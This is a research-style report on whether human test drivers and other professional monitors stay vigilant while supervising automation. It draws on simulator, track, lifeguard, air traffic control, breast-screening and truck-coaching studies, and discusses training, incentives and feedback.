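Real roads offer more variety than simulators. In the review by Cabrall and colleagues, 10 of the 11 on-road driving tasks included other traffic, compared with only 13 of the 27 simulator tasks. Test drivers can also break up monotonous monitoring by driving manually for a while, although their employer may discourage it.

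Other researchers think experiments make people look better at monitoring than they are, because signals come too often. Grier (2003) notes that signals typically make up 2% to 5% of events in the laboratory and may be rarer in real work. Only 8 of the 39 driving tasks that Cabrall and colleagues reviewed had a reported signal rate, and the lowest was 4.8 an hour. A prototype that averages 25 mph and fails every 100 miles fails once every four hours, about 1/19 of that lowest rate. If people miss more when signals are rare, as the prevalence effect suggests, a test driver may miss a larger share than the volunteers did.

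Drivers in takeover experiments also usually get a request to take over, which test drivers often don't. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) note in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* that drivers received a request in 93% of the takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected. By contrast, humans started three-quarters of the 159,840 disengagements in an analysis of real test vehicles. Some of these were precautions rather than responses to failures the vehicle hadn't flagged, but the drivers had to decide for themselves when to act.

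The experiments were also short. In those for which de Winter and colleagues could find the driving time, it averaged 51 minutes including practice, and half lasted 36 minutes or less. Participants often had to take over several times, which gave them little chance to become drowsy or stop expecting a request. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a simulator study, some participants could roughly predict when the next takeover would come. The researchers warned that people might react more slowly on real roads, where they have to intervene less often.

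De Winter and colleagues suspect that researchers favour warnings of five to seven seconds partly because these produce convenient data. The task is exciting but manageable, so most participants provide a usable reaction time. With a shorter warning, more would crash. But at 120 km/h, a car must detect an obstacle 233 metres away to give seven seconds' warning, and a car that can do this reliably should also be able to brake for it. Prototypes are more dangerous when they fail to detect the obstacle at all.

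Both criticisms can be right. A dull laboratory task may make attention fade unusually fast, while frequent signals and short sessions may lead people to miss less than they would on a real shift. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to observe people for many hours while almost nothing went wrong.

### Simulators, test tracks and roads

A simulator has absolute validity if people perform the same in it as they do on the road. It has relative validity if a change in conditions has the same effect in both places. In an example from *Beyond Basics*, a simulator may produce the wrong figures for both sober and drunk drivers, yet still show correctly how alcohol changes their driving. *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance*, which concerns older motorists, describes the absolute validity of simulators as limited.

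Eriksson (2017), in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, compared the unhurried simulator takeovers described earlier with those of 12 people driving a Tesla Model S on English motorways. The insurance required the Tesla drivers to have extra driver training, but they were not professional test drivers. In both settings, drivers were asked to take over or hand back control every 30 to 45 seconds during a drive of about 20 minutes, and they could wait until they felt it was safe to respond.

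The median takeover took 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road in a Tesla. Eriksson, de Winter and Stanton (2018), in *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator*, describe the road times as about 30% faster. Eriksson attributes most of the difference to the setting, including the greater risk on a real road. But the simulator drivers had to press a button on a central touchscreen, while the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk beside the wheel. The Tesla drivers also had more experience with driver assistance.

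This result doesn't contradict the warning that people may react more slowly on real roads. Eriksson's drivers had to take over about 12 times in 20 minutes, so neither group had time to stop expecting takeover requests.

The absolute times clearly differed, but Eriksson argued that the simulator had relative validity because the two sets of times had a correlation of 0.97. However, Eriksson had sorted each set from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and two sorted lists almost always have a high correlation because both go up. The comparison does show that the times were spread out similarly, with a few very slow responses in both settings. To test relative validity, Eriksson would have needed to change a condition in both settings, for instance by giving some drivers a magazine to read.

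*Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* describes an experiment that tested manual driving both on the road and in a simulator. Drivers took a placebo or one of two doses of dronabinol, a form of THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis. With the placebo, their position in the lane varied by 19.6 cm on the road and 20.3 cm in the simulator. With the higher dose, it varied by 22.1 and 23.3 cm. For this measure, the simulator and road results were similar, both in the values themselves and in the effect of the drug.

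Reaction times carried over less well from the simulator to the road. On the road, drivers given the placebo took 2.75 seconds to respond when the car ahead changed speed, compared with 2.29 seconds in the simulator. Eriksson's drivers, by contrast, were slower in the simulator, so a company can't convert simulator times to road times with a single correction.

Results also differ between simulators. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) found shorter takeover times in highly realistic simulators than in simpler ones. People took over faster in urgent situations in the simpler simulators, but more slowly in the realistic ones. The researchers thought the slower takeovers made little sense and that other factors might explain them. Even so, the difference suggests that the direction of an effect may not carry over from one setting to another.

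*Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the poor vehicle control that simulator studies find after a takeover also occurs on a test track. The study recruited 18 Volvo employees who did not work as test drivers, and excluded one from the analysis because of missing data. A hidden driver in the back seat simulated the automation while the participants played a game on a tablet. After 4.5 or 14 minutes, they received a request to take over and then had to steer through a zone of traffic cones at 60 to 70 km/h.

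Every driver took over well before the cones, and nobody crashed. They started steering at least as early as when driving by hand, though they drove slightly faster and accelerated slightly harder. These after-effects were smaller than those in simulator studies. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an experiment on public roads in which drivers regained stable control within five seconds, compared with the 35 to 40 seconds that Merat and colleagues found in a simulator.

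The track may have helped because drivers could feel the car move. But they also got the takeover request five to seven seconds before the cones came into view, while in many simulator studies the request comes when the hazard is already visible. The lower speed and the practice run probably helped too. Pipkorn and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the setting from that of the earlier warning. Being in a real car isn't enough to make people good supervisors, since 28% of drivers hit the obstacle in the Swedish track experiment with no warning.

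Comparing simulators with test fleets is even harder. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* calculates an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers recorded by four companies, compared with 2.72 seconds across published experiments. But the fleets and experiments also differed in their drivers, tasks and timing methods, so the use of simulators may explain little of the gap.

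Findings with a simple physical cause probably carry over best. For example, a driver holding a phone has to put it down before grabbing the wheel in any vehicle. Findings that depend on what people expect are less certain to carry over, because an experiment can't easily reproduce weeks of faultless driving. None of these comparisons measured how many silent failures people miss during long periods of monitoring, which is what a company most needs to know about its test drivers.

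### Why a much better prototype may be little safer to test

As described earlier, Koopman and Osyk argue that drivers may miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. The rate of unhandled failures is the failure rate multiplied by the share missed, so how much safer testing becomes as the failure rate falls depends on how quickly that share rises.

Suppose a prototype fails once every 100 miles and its driver misses 0.1% of the failures. An unhandled failure then occurs every 100,000 miles on average. Engineers improve the system until it fails once every 10,000 miles, but the driver now has so little to do that they miss 5% of failures. An unhandled failure now occurs every 200,000 miles on average, which is only half as often as before, even though the system fails a hundred times less often.

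Testing could even become more dangerous along the way. The table adds three more stages to the example. All the miss rates are illustrative:

| Miles between failures | Share missed | Miles between unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 2,000,000 |

The risk per mile doubles between the first two rows, as in the earlier example of a prototype that fails once an hour. Testing gets safer only when the failure rate falls by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. This must happen eventually, because nobody can miss more than 100% of failures. If a prototype fails once in a million miles, even a driver who never intervenes will face an unhandled failure only that often.

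The greatest danger may therefore come in the middle of development, when the prototype still fails too often to be safe without supervision but too rarely to keep its driver alert. Koopman and Osyk warn companies not to relax supervision at this stage just because the software has improved.

A company also tends to drive more miles as its prototype improves. In the example, a fleet that drives 100,000 miles in the first year would have about one unhandled failure. Once the system is a hundred times better, a fleet driving a million miles a year would have about five a year, even though each mile is twice as safe.

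The miss rate could rise even if drivers stayed equally alert, because engineers are likely to fix common failures first, leaving unusual ones that drivers haven't encountered in training or on the road. This is one reason to consider the types of failure as well as their number.

Some evidence, including the prevalence effect and the Munich simulator experiments, suggests that people miss more failures or react later when failures are rare. But it doesn't show how steeply a test driver's miss rate rises as failures become rarer, and the California records showed only a weak link between a fleet's accumulated miles and its drivers' reaction times. So the numbers in the table could be much too pessimistic or too optimistic.

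Measuring how often test drivers miss failures on the road would take a lot of driving. If a prototype fails once every 10,000 miles and its drivers miss 5% of failures, the company would need about two million miles to observe 200 failures and ten misses. It would also have to search its recordings for failures that nobody reacted to. Staging failures on a closed course would be much quicker, but drivers who expect failures will probably miss fewer of them.

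## Do experience and training protect professional monitors?

Experienced professionals usually notice more than beginners, and in some jobs they also maintain their performance for longer. But their performance still declines in most studies of long monitoring sessions, and a certificate or a few months in the job may make little difference. This evidence comes mainly from air traffic controllers, lifeguards and people who read medical scans, with hardly any from people who supervise vehicles.

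Professionals might monitor well because employers picked people who were already good at it, because years of work taught them what to look for, or because they were trained to stay attentive during a dull task. A company that tests vehicles needs to know which of these matters to decide whether to spend money on recruitment, keeping experienced staff or better courses. Most studies compare working professionals with outsiders, so they can't separate selection from experience. Lifeguards with ten years' experience, for example, may have stayed in the job because they were good at spotting trouble.

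### Controllers and radar operators

In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists*, Thackray and Touchstone (1982) had 16 experienced controllers watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. The controllers taught at the US Federal Aviation Administration's academy and had worked in the field for an average of about 12 years. The screen always showed 16 aircraft. Ten times in each half-hour, the altitude shown for one of them jumped outside set limits, and the controller had to press a button. The comparison group was 16 college students from an earlier study.

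The controllers were faster throughout. In total, they missed 2 of 640 signals, while the students missed somewhere between 13 and 23. But both groups slowed down by about the same amount in the last half-hour. In earlier experiments with this task, the slowing came mainly from a few very long delays, which suggests lapses of attention. The controllers rated their own attention higher than the students rated theirs, even though they found the task more monotonous.

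The controllers started at a higher level than the students, but their performance declined at a similar rate. With 16 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in the rate of decline. The students were also younger, and half of the controllers did a slightly different version of the task. The task also left time to recover from lapses. A wrong altitude stayed on the screen for up to a minute, so a controller who stopped paying attention for ten seconds could still catch it. A test vehicle at 40 mph would travel about 180 metres in that time.

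Whether experts decline "more slowly" than beginners can also depend on the measure used. Suppose experts' detection rate falls from 90% to 80% over a watch and beginners' falls from 70% to 60%. Both drop by ten percentage points, but the experts' miss rate doubles, from 10% to 20%, while the beginners' rises by a third, from 30% to 40%. The experts are still safer monitors at the end of the watch because they miss half as much as the beginners.

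Pigeau et al. (1995), in *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators*, studied the military radar operators who identify aircraft entering Canadian airspace. They found that detection could slow over a watch, though less than in laboratory studies, and that the midnight shift was particularly vulnerable. But a later summary of field research lists what appears to be the same study as having found no decline.

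Recordings of brain activity are consistent with professionals losing vigilance over time. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020), professional Italian air traffic controllers supervised simulated traffic for 45 minutes while automation did most of the work. An EEG-based index of their vigilance fell from the beginning of the session to the end. It also fell in a second session, in which the automation handed work back to them when the index dropped. But Sebastiani and colleagues had built the index by assuming that controllers were less vigilant at the end of a 15-minute calibration session than at the start, and they didn't measure whether anyone missed a conflict between aircraft. The result therefore shows that the controllers' brain activity changed over time, but not that they became unsafe.

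Research on controllers is growing quickly but concentrates on measuring their state. In *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) reviewed 34 studies, 22 of them with professional controllers. They concluded that traffic, time at the desk, time of day and the passivity that automation brings affect vigilance together, and that existing models don't capture this well. It would therefore be unwise to treat the 90 minutes for which the academy's controllers held steady as a safe limit for anyone else.

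### Lifeguards

Lifeguards, like test drivers, watch a scene full of harmless movement for a dangerous event that is rare and may be quiet, and someone can die if they miss it.

Sharpe, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *An expert-novice comparison of lifeguard specific vigilance performance*, tested ten experienced lifeguards, with about nine years in the job on average, ten new ones with about two months, and ten people who had never been lifeguards. Each person watched an animated pool for an hour on nine consecutive days. Eleven swimmers slipped under the water during each hour, without waving or splashing. The researchers varied the number of swimmers and how long each drowning took. The table gives the share of drownings that people caught in three of the nine conditions, and the average across all nine:

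| Scene | Experienced | New lifeguards | Never lifeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 swimmers, 90-second drownings | 87% | 75% | 73% |
| 32 swimmers, 30-second drownings | 45% | 14% | 11% |
| 48 swimmers, 10-second drownings | 15% | 1% | 2% |
| All nine conditions | 50% | 29% | 28% |

The experienced lifeguards also raised fewer false alarms than the new ones, so they weren't simply more willing to press the button. The new lifeguards did no better than members of the public, even though they were certified and working at pools and beaches.

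All three groups got worse over the hour, but Sharpe and colleagues report that the experienced lifeguards kept up their performance for longer. This is better evidence of a slower decline than the radar study offers, though it has two problems. The drownings came in the same places and order in every video, so some of the decline may have occurred because the later ones were harder to see. In the crowded scenes, the beginners also caught so few drownings that they had little room to get worse.

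The group's later work supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond certification*, Sharpe, Smith and colleagues describe a 30-minute experiment in which lifeguards with about ten years' experience detected 4.7 of 6 drownings on average, compared with 2.7 for people with no experience. Performance declined in both groups, but later among the lifeguards. Half of the testing used film of a real pool instead of an animation, and the pattern over time was similar. In *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*, Sharpe and Smith found that as performance declined, people also changed how often and how long they fixed their eyes on parts of the scene. More experienced lifeguards maintained their number of fixations for longer.

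Other researchers also found that certification adds little. *Changes in Lifeguards’ Hazard Detection and Eye Movements with Experience* describes a 2010 study in which lifeguards noticed more critical events than untrained people, but no more than people given brief training. In a 2012 study, experienced instructors did better than certified lifeguards, who did not differ significantly from non-lifeguards.

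Long experience may help people sustain their attention because experts need less effort to recognise what matters, which leaves them more in reserve. The experienced lifeguards in the nine-day study rated the watch as less demanding than the others did. *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption* links operators' skill in using cues to how much mental capacity their routine tasks take up. For a test driver, the useful cues might be the way a particular prototype creeps forward before a bad turn, or the point at which it normally starts to brake. Unlike the signs of drowning, which stay much the same from year to year, some of these cues can go out of date overnight when the software is updated.

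### When the signal waits

The strongest evidence that vigilance does not inevitably decline comes from breast screening. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the decisions that 360 qualified readers in England made during their normal work on the mammograms of more than a million women. Each reader had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year.

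The share of cancers that readers caught didn't change as they worked through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which takes most readers over two hours. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms. Their time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think readers became more cautious about reporting a cancer but no less able to see one. Readers had been calling back so many women with minimal signs that the extra caution didn't make them miss more cancers.

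A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists was slightly less reassuring. False alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers found also fell, by about 5%.

These readers had advantages that a test driver lacks. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, so a five-second lapse only delays the reader by five seconds, and readers could rest when they chose. This control over pace may be important. In an airport study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, the performance of 22 professional baggage screeners showed little sign of decline when images came at a low or medium rate, but did decline when the rate was high. Screeners don't necessarily perform well to begin with, either. In one undercover test at airports, they missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives.

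Road traffic sets the pace of a test driver's work, so the findings on controllers and lifeguards probably apply better than those on mammogram readers. Still, the breast-screening result shows that a decline found in the laboratory may not occur in skilled work where people control the pace, and that a company should measure how its own drivers behave rather than assume it.

### Do experts over-rely on automation?

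Skill at a task doesn't necessarily protect people from trusting a machine too much. The radar study also tested this, using two groups of eight controllers. One group corrected each wrong altitude themselves. The other group was told that a computer would do it and that they needed to act only if it failed, which it never did. The backup group tended to respond more slowly, but the difference wasn't significant, and one person in each group missed a single signal. Thackray and Touchstone thought that the two versions of the task might have been too similar, or that the controllers' training had kept them attentive. The groups were too small to show which explanation is right.

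Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review of complacency and bias in the use of automation that both experts and beginners become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate the problem. They also concluded that training and instructions don't reliably prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong or to overlook what it fails to point out.

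Experience might not make test drivers better monitors. Someone who supervises a prototype for two years learns more about its mistakes but also gets used to seeing it drive safely, as the test driver in Tempe may have done. Years of service are therefore a poor measure of how well a test driver monitors. How recently the driver has had to catch a serious mistake may be a better one.

### Professional drivers

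Few takeover studies compare truck, bus, taxi or police drivers with ordinary motorists on the same task, so there is little direct evidence that driving for a living makes people better at supervising automation. Test drivers' recorded reaction times look fast, but their companies measured them in different ways and only after an alert.

Brookhuis and de Waard tested 25 professional bus drivers in an older simulator study. According to Calvert and colleagues, the two researchers concluded that an ordinary licence shouldn't automatically entitle someone to drive a semi-automated vehicle, and they wanted a compulsory simulator test, as in aviation. They evidently didn't think professional experience was enough preparation by itself.

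In a more recent study, *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues recruited eight professional assessors from the Dutch licensing authority, whose work includes training new driving examiners. Each assessor sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road on a screen, while a hidden professional driver drove. The car appeared to drive itself in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The assessors had to monitor it, take over when necessary and say aloud what they were thinking.

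The sessions lasted 73 minutes on average. The assessors received 88 requests to take over, 4 of which were more urgent repeats of an earlier request. They also took over 43 times without being asked, often because the experimenter had let a large gap open ahead. Their comments suggest that they kept checking the mirrors and neighbouring lanes, and wanted to know at all times where they had room to move. Bazilinskyy and colleagues concluded that the assessors stayed attentive even though a Level 3 system is supposed to let drivers look away.

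A good test driver should behave this way, but the study had no ordinary drivers for comparison and didn't measure whether detection fell over time. The instruction to monitor and talk may have kept the assessors engaged, as may the regular requests, which came about every seven minutes on average. The study also didn't test whether they would notice a rare, silent failure. It does show that assessors can keep their habit of scanning when they move from driving to supervising, at least for about an hour in heavy traffic.

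Years of manual driving probably help a test driver spot hazards, such as places where a pedestrian might step out, but they probably don't help the driver judge whether the automation will handle those hazards.

### What training can improve

Practice makes takeovers faster, as described earlier, but it isn't clear how much of the gain remains after months in which nothing goes wrong. How people practise also seems to matter. In a 2019 experiment by Ebnali and colleagues, described by Calvert and colleagues, simulator training worked better than video training. Both made people's trust in automated cars more moderate.

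The best evidence that training can improve detection comes from lifeguards. In the second experiment in *Beyond certification*, Sharpe and colleagues randomly assigned 48 working lifeguards to three groups. One group had a half-hour online session each week for four weeks. They watched five-minute clips of the animated pool, with 96 drownings in all, and wrote down how many people had drowned, where and when. If anyone missed a drowning, the trainer replayed it and pointed it out. A second group spent the same time on a demanding memory game, and a third had no training.

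All the lifeguards took a 30-minute test with film of a real pool before and after the drowning practice or memory game. The drowning practice significantly improved detection, while the memory game had no measurable effect. Because the lifeguards were randomly assigned and both groups took the test twice, neither selection nor familiarity with the film can explain the gain. The trainers gave no advice on how to scan or stay attentive, so two hours of practice with feedback was apparently enough. However, the final test came the day after training ended and included a new drowning every five minutes, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts for months or holds up when nothing happens all day.

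Test companies could easily copy this training. They have recordings of their own prototypes' mistakes and could show drivers clips with and without a failure, ask when they would have taken over, and replay the ones they missed. The memory game did not work, which suggests that general "brain training" is a poor substitute for practice with the hazards drivers face on the job.

### What nobody has measured in test drivers

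AVSC recommends training in which drivers practice with deliberate failures, learn to anticipate what other road users will do, and learn techniques for staying attentive while the automation drives. Trainees have to pass a written test and a driving test. British guidance calls for drivers who can anticipate the need to intervene.

Courses range from less than two days for the Oxfordshire bus drivers to three weeks at Uber. For comparison, two large British bus operators train new drivers of ordinary buses for about three weeks and then pair them with a mentor. There is no good evidence on how long a course needs to be. No published study appears to have measured whether any course helps test drivers detect failures over a shift, or whether trained test drivers' monitoring declines more slowly than other people's.

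A convincing study would randomly assign working test drivers to the usual training, either alone or with added practice at detecting failures. The drivers would supervise full two-hour stints on a closed track, and the researchers would stage a silent failure early in some stints and late in others. Some stints would contain no failure, so that drivers didn't learn to expect one. The researchers would count needless takeovers as well as missed failures, since the training might only teach drivers to grab the wheel more often, and would test everyone again some months later. A group of ordinary drivers doing the same stints would show how much difference being a professional makes.

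It would need to be fairly large. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of failures that the two groups miss, the number of staged failures needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, is about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the extra practice cut misses from 20% to 10%, the study would need 196 failures in each group to detect the difference. With one failure per two-hour stint, that is nearly 800 hours of driving, not counting the uneventful stints. A company with 50 test drivers would need about eight such stints from each, and somewhat more because failures faced by the same driver aren't independent. Testing whether training slows the decline, rather than just raising the starting point, would take roughly four times as much data for an effect of the same size.

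A cheaper first step would be for test fleets to borrow a method from aviation, which they could do immediately and at almost no cost. *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers* gave 17 licensed controllers a three-minute test before their shift, during a break and after the shift, and used 36 young adults who had been awake for 20 hours as a benchmark for fatigue. The same test would show a fleet how alert its drivers are when they get out of the vehicle, but not whether they would have noticed the van.

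## Do pay, feedback and accountability keep people watching?

Training can teach test drivers what to look for, but they still have to keep looking for hours when nothing goes wrong. In the laboratory, people concentrate better when mistakes cost them money, and regular feedback sometimes slows the decline in their attention. Both are hard to use on the road, because a good prototype fails so rarely that employers have almost no responses to reward or score. Employers can more easily check whether drivers watch the road and stay off their phones. Evidence from trucking suggests that such checks can change behaviour if a supervisor follows up on them.

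### Paying for attention

An incentive can raise performance throughout a watch without slowing the decline. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016) looked for both better overall performance and a slower decline in 72 young adults from local universities. Photographs of cities and mountains faded into one another every 0.8 seconds. People had to press a key for each city but not for the mountains, which made up a tenth of the pictures.

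Everyone did the task twice. In one version they started with $18 and lost 25 cents for each mistake over a mountain. In another, they could lose the whole $18 on a single mountain with a green outline. The researchers said it would appear at random, but it always came after ten minutes. The table shows how sensitivity (*d′*) changed per minute before that point:

| Group | First task | Change | Second task | Change |
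|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small losses | −0.08 | One large loss | −0.01 |
| 2 | One large loss | −0.11 | Small losses | −0.07 |
| 3 | No money | −0.11 | One large loss | 0.00 |
| 4 | One large loss | −0.03 | One large loss | +0.02 |

People who faced small losses were more accurate overall than unpaid people in an earlier study by the same team, but their accuracy still declined at the usual rate. The prospect of one large loss removed the decline in all three groups that had already practised the task, but in only one of the two groups that had not.

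Esterman and colleagues attribute the difference to how much people still had to lose. With small losses, the money at stake shrinks as the task nears its end, so daydreaming becomes relatively more attractive, while the large loss stays the same size until the marked picture appears. They also describe an experiment in which performance fell over two hours and recovered once the researchers offered an incentive, so incentives may still work near the end of a long stint.

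Test drivers already have much to lose, because a missed failure could kill someone. But the volunteers knew that the moment with $18 at stake would come within a short session. At an average of 25 mph, a prototype that fails every 10,000 miles fails about once every 400 hours. The experiment doesn't show that such a rare threat has the same effect, or that the effect would last beyond ten minutes.

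Newer work confirms that money raises the level of attention. In *Not all benefits are equal*, Chidharom, Vogel and Rosenberg (2026) gave 30 people a similar task with letters or numbers for 35 minutes, changing the stakes every 20 trials. People wrongly pressed on 32.7% of the rare trials when nothing was at stake, 21.4% when an error cost 20 cents, 17.8% when a correct response earned 20 cents, and 14.8% when both applied.

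The combination did best, but it also doubled the difference in pay between right and wrong responses. People responded about 20 milliseconds more slowly when money was at stake, so some of the improvement may have come from taking more care over each key press. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of pay from that of feedback, because people saw whether they had been right on paid trials but saw only $0.00 on unpaid ones.

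Penalties alone did no better than rewards alone. However, *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making* found a stronger effect for losses. Its tests included a ten-minute reaction task with 30 students.

Incentives other than cash can also slow the decline. Robison and Nguyen (2023) turned a simple reaction test into a game against two computerised opponents, and people slowed down less over time than in the standard test. Points helped when there was no competition, but adding them to the competition made no further difference. *Piece-Rate Time-Based Incentives Improve Sustained Attention* (Garner, Shuman and Robison, 2024) tested telling people that the length of the session would depend partly on how well they did. They still slowed down, but less than people without that incentive. Copying this would be risky for an employer, because test drivers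 who could go home early for good scores would have a reason to hide their mistakes.

An hourly wage is a different kind of incentive, because the driver earns the same whether or not they are watching. Trach (2025) notes that earlier experiments didn't separate the effect of paying people for attention from the effect of their being more motivated or alert in general. Raising test drivers' wages might therefore help a company keep experienced staff without making them any more watchful in the second hour of a stint.

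### Telling people how they are doing

Psychologists call feedback on how well someone keeps watch "knowledge of results". Jane Mackworth and many later researchers found that it improved performance, and in several experiments it also reduced the decline in performance over time. Even false feedback helped in some studies, as long as people believed it. However, Robison and colleagues found four published studies in which feedback didn't improve performance.

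Their own experiments had similarly mixed results. In the first, 595 students watched letters flash for 40 milliseconds and pressed a key only for an "O"-shaped zero, not for a D or a backward D. The nine-minute task had five blocks. After each block, half the students saw their accuracy for ten seconds, while the others had the same pause without a score. Sensitivity fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by only 0.03 with it. Part of this difference came from a jump in performance just after the first score appeared.

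A second experiment with 99 students doubled the length of the task. Performance declined in both groups, but less among students who received scores. In the third, with 281 students at a more selective university, feedback made no difference. Robison and colleagues then compared the first and third experiments and found that feedback had helped mainly people who did worse on reasoning tests. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the experiments took place at different universities, so this possible explanation needs to be tested in a new experiment.

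Students who received feedback didn't report being more motivated. Robison and colleagues think feedback may work by showing people that they have slipped, which they often don't notice. That would help a test driver, who may miss a hazard and never find out because the other road user moved out of the way.

Feedback during training can also help after the feedback stops. In an experiment by Teo and colleagues, soldiers learned to detect improvised bombs, and those who received feedback while learning later did better in a test without it. Their performance still declined during the test. This supports having drivers practice with recorded failures, but it doesn't suggest that a good course will keep them equally alert all day.

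### Planting signals to find

People can get feedback on how well they watch only if there is something for them to catch or miss. Airport X-ray software provides this by projecting a fictional gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to report it, and the software then reveals that it was a test. The planted images give screeners something to find, let supervisors see how many they catch, and let screeners learn what they missed. They should also make screeners less likely to overlook things that almost never appear.

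This kind of score measures how well a screener finds the images in the software's library, which may differ from what a smuggler would hide. Missing a fake threat harms nobody, but a planted failure in a moving vehicle could injure people even if the driver catches it, for example if the driver brakes suddenly in front of a lorry. AVSC therefore allows deliberate faults only on closed courses, where drivers are likely to expect them.

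A company could instead plant a harmless error on a screen, such as the wrong speed limit while the vehicle obeys the right one, and have the driver report it by pressing a button. But this would reward drivers for looking at the display, and a driver who took the error seriously might still grab the wheel. The company would have to suspend any such test in difficult traffic.

### Making people answerable

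Another approach is to tell people that they will have to explain their performance. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 2000. People held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors due to automation bias, or over-reliance on an automated aid. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites the experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance, but notes that little research has examined accountability when people work with automation.

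An earlier paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), likewise reported benefits among people who perceived themselves as accountable. The difference between perceived and imposed accountability turned out to matter with professionals. *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) tested experienced crews of automated aircraft in airline-style cockpits and found that imposing accountability on the pilots made no significant difference to their performance.

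Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues found this only when they looked back through the data. Conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more, so the result doesn't show that an employer can make pilots feel accountable.

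Test drivers are probably more like the pilots than like volunteers with nothing at stake. They already know they are responsible for other people's safety, so another reminder before a shift may add little. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A supervisor discussing a missed hazard should therefore show the driver the recording instead of relying on the driver's memory.

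### Cameras and coaching in trucks

Truck fleets offer better evidence on accountability at work, because many record their drivers and some have tested what happens when supervisors use the recordings. *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors* followed drivers in a long-haul and a short-haul fleet during normal deliveries. For the first four weeks, a video device recorded risky events, but managers couldn't see them. For the remaining 13 weeks, a light gave drivers feedback and managers coached them about recorded events when necessary. The results were consistent across the two fleets, but because the study compared drivers with their own first four weeks, other changes during the trial could have affected the results.

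A longer trial did have a control group. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (2017) compared in-cab warning lights with video-based coaching in 315 vehicles over about two years. The vehicles were used in local trucking and in support work for oil and gas companies. According to slides from the CDC, the US public-health agency, recorders at the truck sites ran for five months before anyone received feedback. Drivers in one group then had six months of warning lights, followed by six months of lights and coaching. Two other sites recorded events throughout without giving feedback.

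NIOSH, the CDC's workplace-safety institute, concludes that these systems can reduce risky driving when supervisors also coach drivers with the video. Timing seems to matter too. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022) reports a Virginia Tech finding that coaching worked better within a week of the event. The events in that study included phone use and drowsiness, according to Truck Drivers US's *How Effective Are In-Cab Monitoring and Coaching Systems?*

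The number of crashes that coaching prevents is less certain. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020) gives a Virginia Tech estimate that it prevents 20% to 52.2% of large-truck crashes involving driver error, at a cost of $525 per vehicle plus $40 a month. NIOSH still asks whether drivers with more hard-braking events have more crashes.

Truck drivers also cause many of their own recorded events, for example by braking late, but in a test vehicle the automation does the braking. The findings on phones and drowsiness should apply better to test drivers. A test company would have to review recordings within days, which Uber's supervisors rarely did before the Tempe crash.

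### Why a bonus for catching failures won't work

A test driver who covers 100 miles a shift and works 230 shifts a year drives 23,000 miles. If the prototype fails once every 10,000 miles, the driver faces two or three failures a year. In a year with two failures, a driver who catches 95% of failures has a 90% chance of catching both, and one who catches 80% has a 64% chance, so a yearly bonus for catching every failure would depend mostly on luck.

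Paying drivers a bonus for each takeover would encourage needless takeovers, while a bonus for uninterrupted automated miles would encourage them to wait when they should act. Paying only for averted crashes would be worse, because it would reward drivers for letting a situation become dangerous before stepping in.

Scoring responses to harmless probes, such as the arm buzzes researchers use on real roads, would provide much more data. With 200 probes a month, a driver who responds to 90% in the long run would usually score between 86% and 94%. That is precise enough to spot a large drop, and several months of data would be enough to compare the first hour of a stint with the second.

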